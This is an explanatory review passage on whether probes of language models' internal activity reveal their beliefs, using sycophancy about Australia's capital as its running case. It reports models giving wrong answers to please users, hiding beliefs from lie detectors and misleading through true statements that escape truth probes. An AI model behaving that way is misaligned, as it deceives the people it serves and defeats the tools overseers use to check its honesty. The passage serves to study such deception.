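A question about Australia's capital can separate some of the things a probe might be detecting. A probe for what textbooks say would favour Canberra, but one for what people commonly believe might favour Sydney, a widespread mistake. A probe for what the user believes would favour Sydney once the teacher gave an opinion, and a probe for how likely the words are might do the same, because the teacher has just written "Sydney". A probe that keeps favouring Canberra under pressure has passed a harder test than most, but it could still be detecting what textbooks say.

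Even an accurate probe may not reveal the model's own view. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor forecasts well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed forecasts and buys shares according to his own. A probe can similarly turn a model's activity into a correct answer that plays no part in what the model does.

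Probes and outputs also disagree when the model isn't tailoring its answers to a user. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both early base models, on three sets of questions with two possible answers. The probes were more accurate in every comparison. The largest gap was in GPT-J, where the probe was right on 71.0% of one set and the model's output on 50.4%.

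Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the model and the probe by how confident each was. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. For example, the model might give the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 while the probe gives the correct one 0.55. The probe counts as right, but its answer is hardly evidence of hidden knowledge. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model do well on different questions. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, though the researchers don't claim that the model intends anything. Only one of the three question sets contained many such cases, and the probe also made many errors on that set.

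Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Some of it may also have come from the labelled examples used to train them. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets.

These models are small and old, but the result suggests that sycophancy experiments should measure, as a control, how often the probe and the model disagree when the user applies no pressure. If they disagree on 15% of questions without pressure and 20% with it, that is evidence of at most a 5-point effect from the user.

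### Four standards for a belief

A representation that guides the model has a better claim to be called a belief than one that a probe can only decode. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether a representation counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

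To meet the accuracy standard, a truth probe must give mostly correct readings on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Probes do this well when the statements are plain. Pressured runs are a less suitable test because the model may have come to believe something false. If the probe scores "The capital is Sydney" as true after the teacher's message, it may have stopped working, or it may have correctly detected the model's new false belief. Checking the reading against an atlas can't show which of these happened.

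Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If "Canberra is the capital" scores as true, then "Canberra is not the capital" should score as false, and rewording either sentence should make little difference. Truth probes meet this standard only in some layers. In early layers, they can rank negated statements backwards. Coherence alone can't identify a belief, because Alice's opinions about film reviews were just as coherent as the truth.

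Uniformity requires the same way of decoding to work across subjects, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude any direction whose sign flips with the subject. This rules out the direction that reversed for chakras but not for general science. Plain truth probes also do badly because they mostly miss sycophantic answers. But Herrmann and Levinstein regard this standard as partly practical, so what counts as uniform depends on the methods available. Many of the eight existing probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed when a model played someone with false beliefs, but a probe trained on better examples still tracked the facts. Some failures of uniformity may therefore come from the probe.

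The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as a person would rely on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, after researchers have pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation to give advice.

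The evidence on whether models use their truth representations is mixed. Marks and Tegmark could change whether a model labelled a statement true, but this is a narrower test than the one with the umbrella. Steering along Ying and colleagues' general truth direction slightly reduced the correct answer's lead. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the heads that respond to a user's errors made the model agree with wrong claims far more often, so those heads affect its behaviour, at least on claims it would otherwise reject.

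A model that doesn't say "Canberra" may still be using a belief about Canberra. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are as useful to a system that aims to deceive as to one that aims to tell the truth. If a model agrees with the teacher that Sydney is the capital but still sends them to Canberra to see parliament, it is withholding the correct answer in one place and using it in another.

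The four standards apply at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief must be during a conversation, since a model can reasonably update on what it reads. The model also reads the teacher's opinion, so its answer could change because its belief has changed.

### Is the answer a lie?

A person usually lies by saying something they believe is false so that someone else will believe it. Ying and colleagues call models' changed answers "sycophantic lying". On this view, the model represents the answer "Sydney" as false and asserts it anyway. The readable error signals support this view, as do the cases where a model reached the correct option in its private reasoning but then gave another in its reply.

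However, a change in the model's answer between the plain and pressured runs isn't enough to establish a lie. The model must also still represent its first answer as true when it gives the second. In Ying and colleagues' data, the model gives its second answer just after a Stanford professor has named a different answer from its first. A student who changed their mind after hearing that would be too trusting, but not dishonest.

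Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models do something similar. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 along with Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on exam questions that each model answered correctly without pressure. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both prompts said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

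If the models had named the wrong answer only to please the user, they should have gone back to the correct one when the user couldn't see their response. They didn't, which is good evidence against a calculated attempt to please. They may still have agreed out of habit, because training that rewards agreement could leave a model agreeing whether or not the user is watching.

Other sources also influenced the models' answers, often more than the user did. When the user and an apparently reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions less often than Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also adopted a credible source's suggestions much less often (27% against 98%), even though half of all these suggestions were correct.

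Shapira and colleagues also found a link inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B between sycophancy and accepting valid corrections. In each model, they set to zero 1,000 weights chosen only for their effect on sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts and reference works. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours seem to depend on only some of the same weights. An unsupported claim also influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

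If sycophancy is mostly excessive updating, the wrong answer is closer to gullibility than to lying. Similarly, a model that fails to retrieve Canberra and repeats the city it has just read is making a mistake. But failed retrieval doesn't explain some cases well. In one of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's conversations, the model rejected the claim about swimming and cramps in four replies, then largely endorsed it in the fifth. Its corrections were still in the conversation, so it didn't need to retrieve them from memory.

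Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model has no single belief for its answer to contradict. They describe a game of twenty questions in which the model says it has thought of an object. If the player regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that fits all its previous answers, because it never settled on one. In the same way, they argue, a model has no authentic voice behind its characters. If it names Canberra as Australia's capital when playing a knowledgeable assistant and Sydney when playing a flatterer, neither answer is what the model itself believes. On this view, the model can't literally lie, although it can play a character who does.

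Shanahan and colleagues still think that we can tell kinds of falsehood apart by a model's behaviour. If the model is making things up, its answers should vary widely when it generates them again. If it is playing an honest character with wrong information, its answers should stay the same. If it is playing a deceiver, its answers may also stay the same for one listener but change with what the listener knows, as with a car dealer who lies about the mileage only to buyers who haven't seen it.

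Sycophancy resembles the third pattern because the answer depends on the user. But a model that updates too readily on what users tell it would produce the same pattern without playing a deceiver. A sycophantic model also differs from the dealer in that it repeats something the teacher already believes, whereas the dealer exploits what the buyer doesn't know.

The role-play argument concerns base models, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how far it holds after further training. Most of the sycophancy experiments use chat models. Herrmann and Levinstein also dispute a related claim from Shanahan's earlier work, that a system which only predicts words can't really know anything. Evolution selected people for reproduction rather than true beliefs, yet people track the truth because it helps them, and a model might likewise track it because it helps predict text. If one representation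 met the four standards in every role, that would be a reason to attribute the belief to the model rather than to a character. So far the persona experiments offer some evidence of such a representation for established facts, but the chakra conversation is evidence against it.

Lie detectors can't yet establish whether a model is sincere when it gives a wrong answer. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs and verified the beliefs in their written reasoning. Detectors based on internal activity or output probabilities had worked on models instructed to lie, but were much less accurate on these models. A judge that read the reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the verification favoured beliefs visible in the text. If a detector finds no lie in the answer "Sydney", that is therefore weak evidence that the model was sincere.

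A model can also mislead someone without lying. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive using statements that aren't false. For example, a model could tell the teacher who thinks Sydney is the capital that Sydney is Australia's largest city and the seat of many national institutions. The teacher would probably take this as confirmation, but a truth probe would have no false statement to detect.
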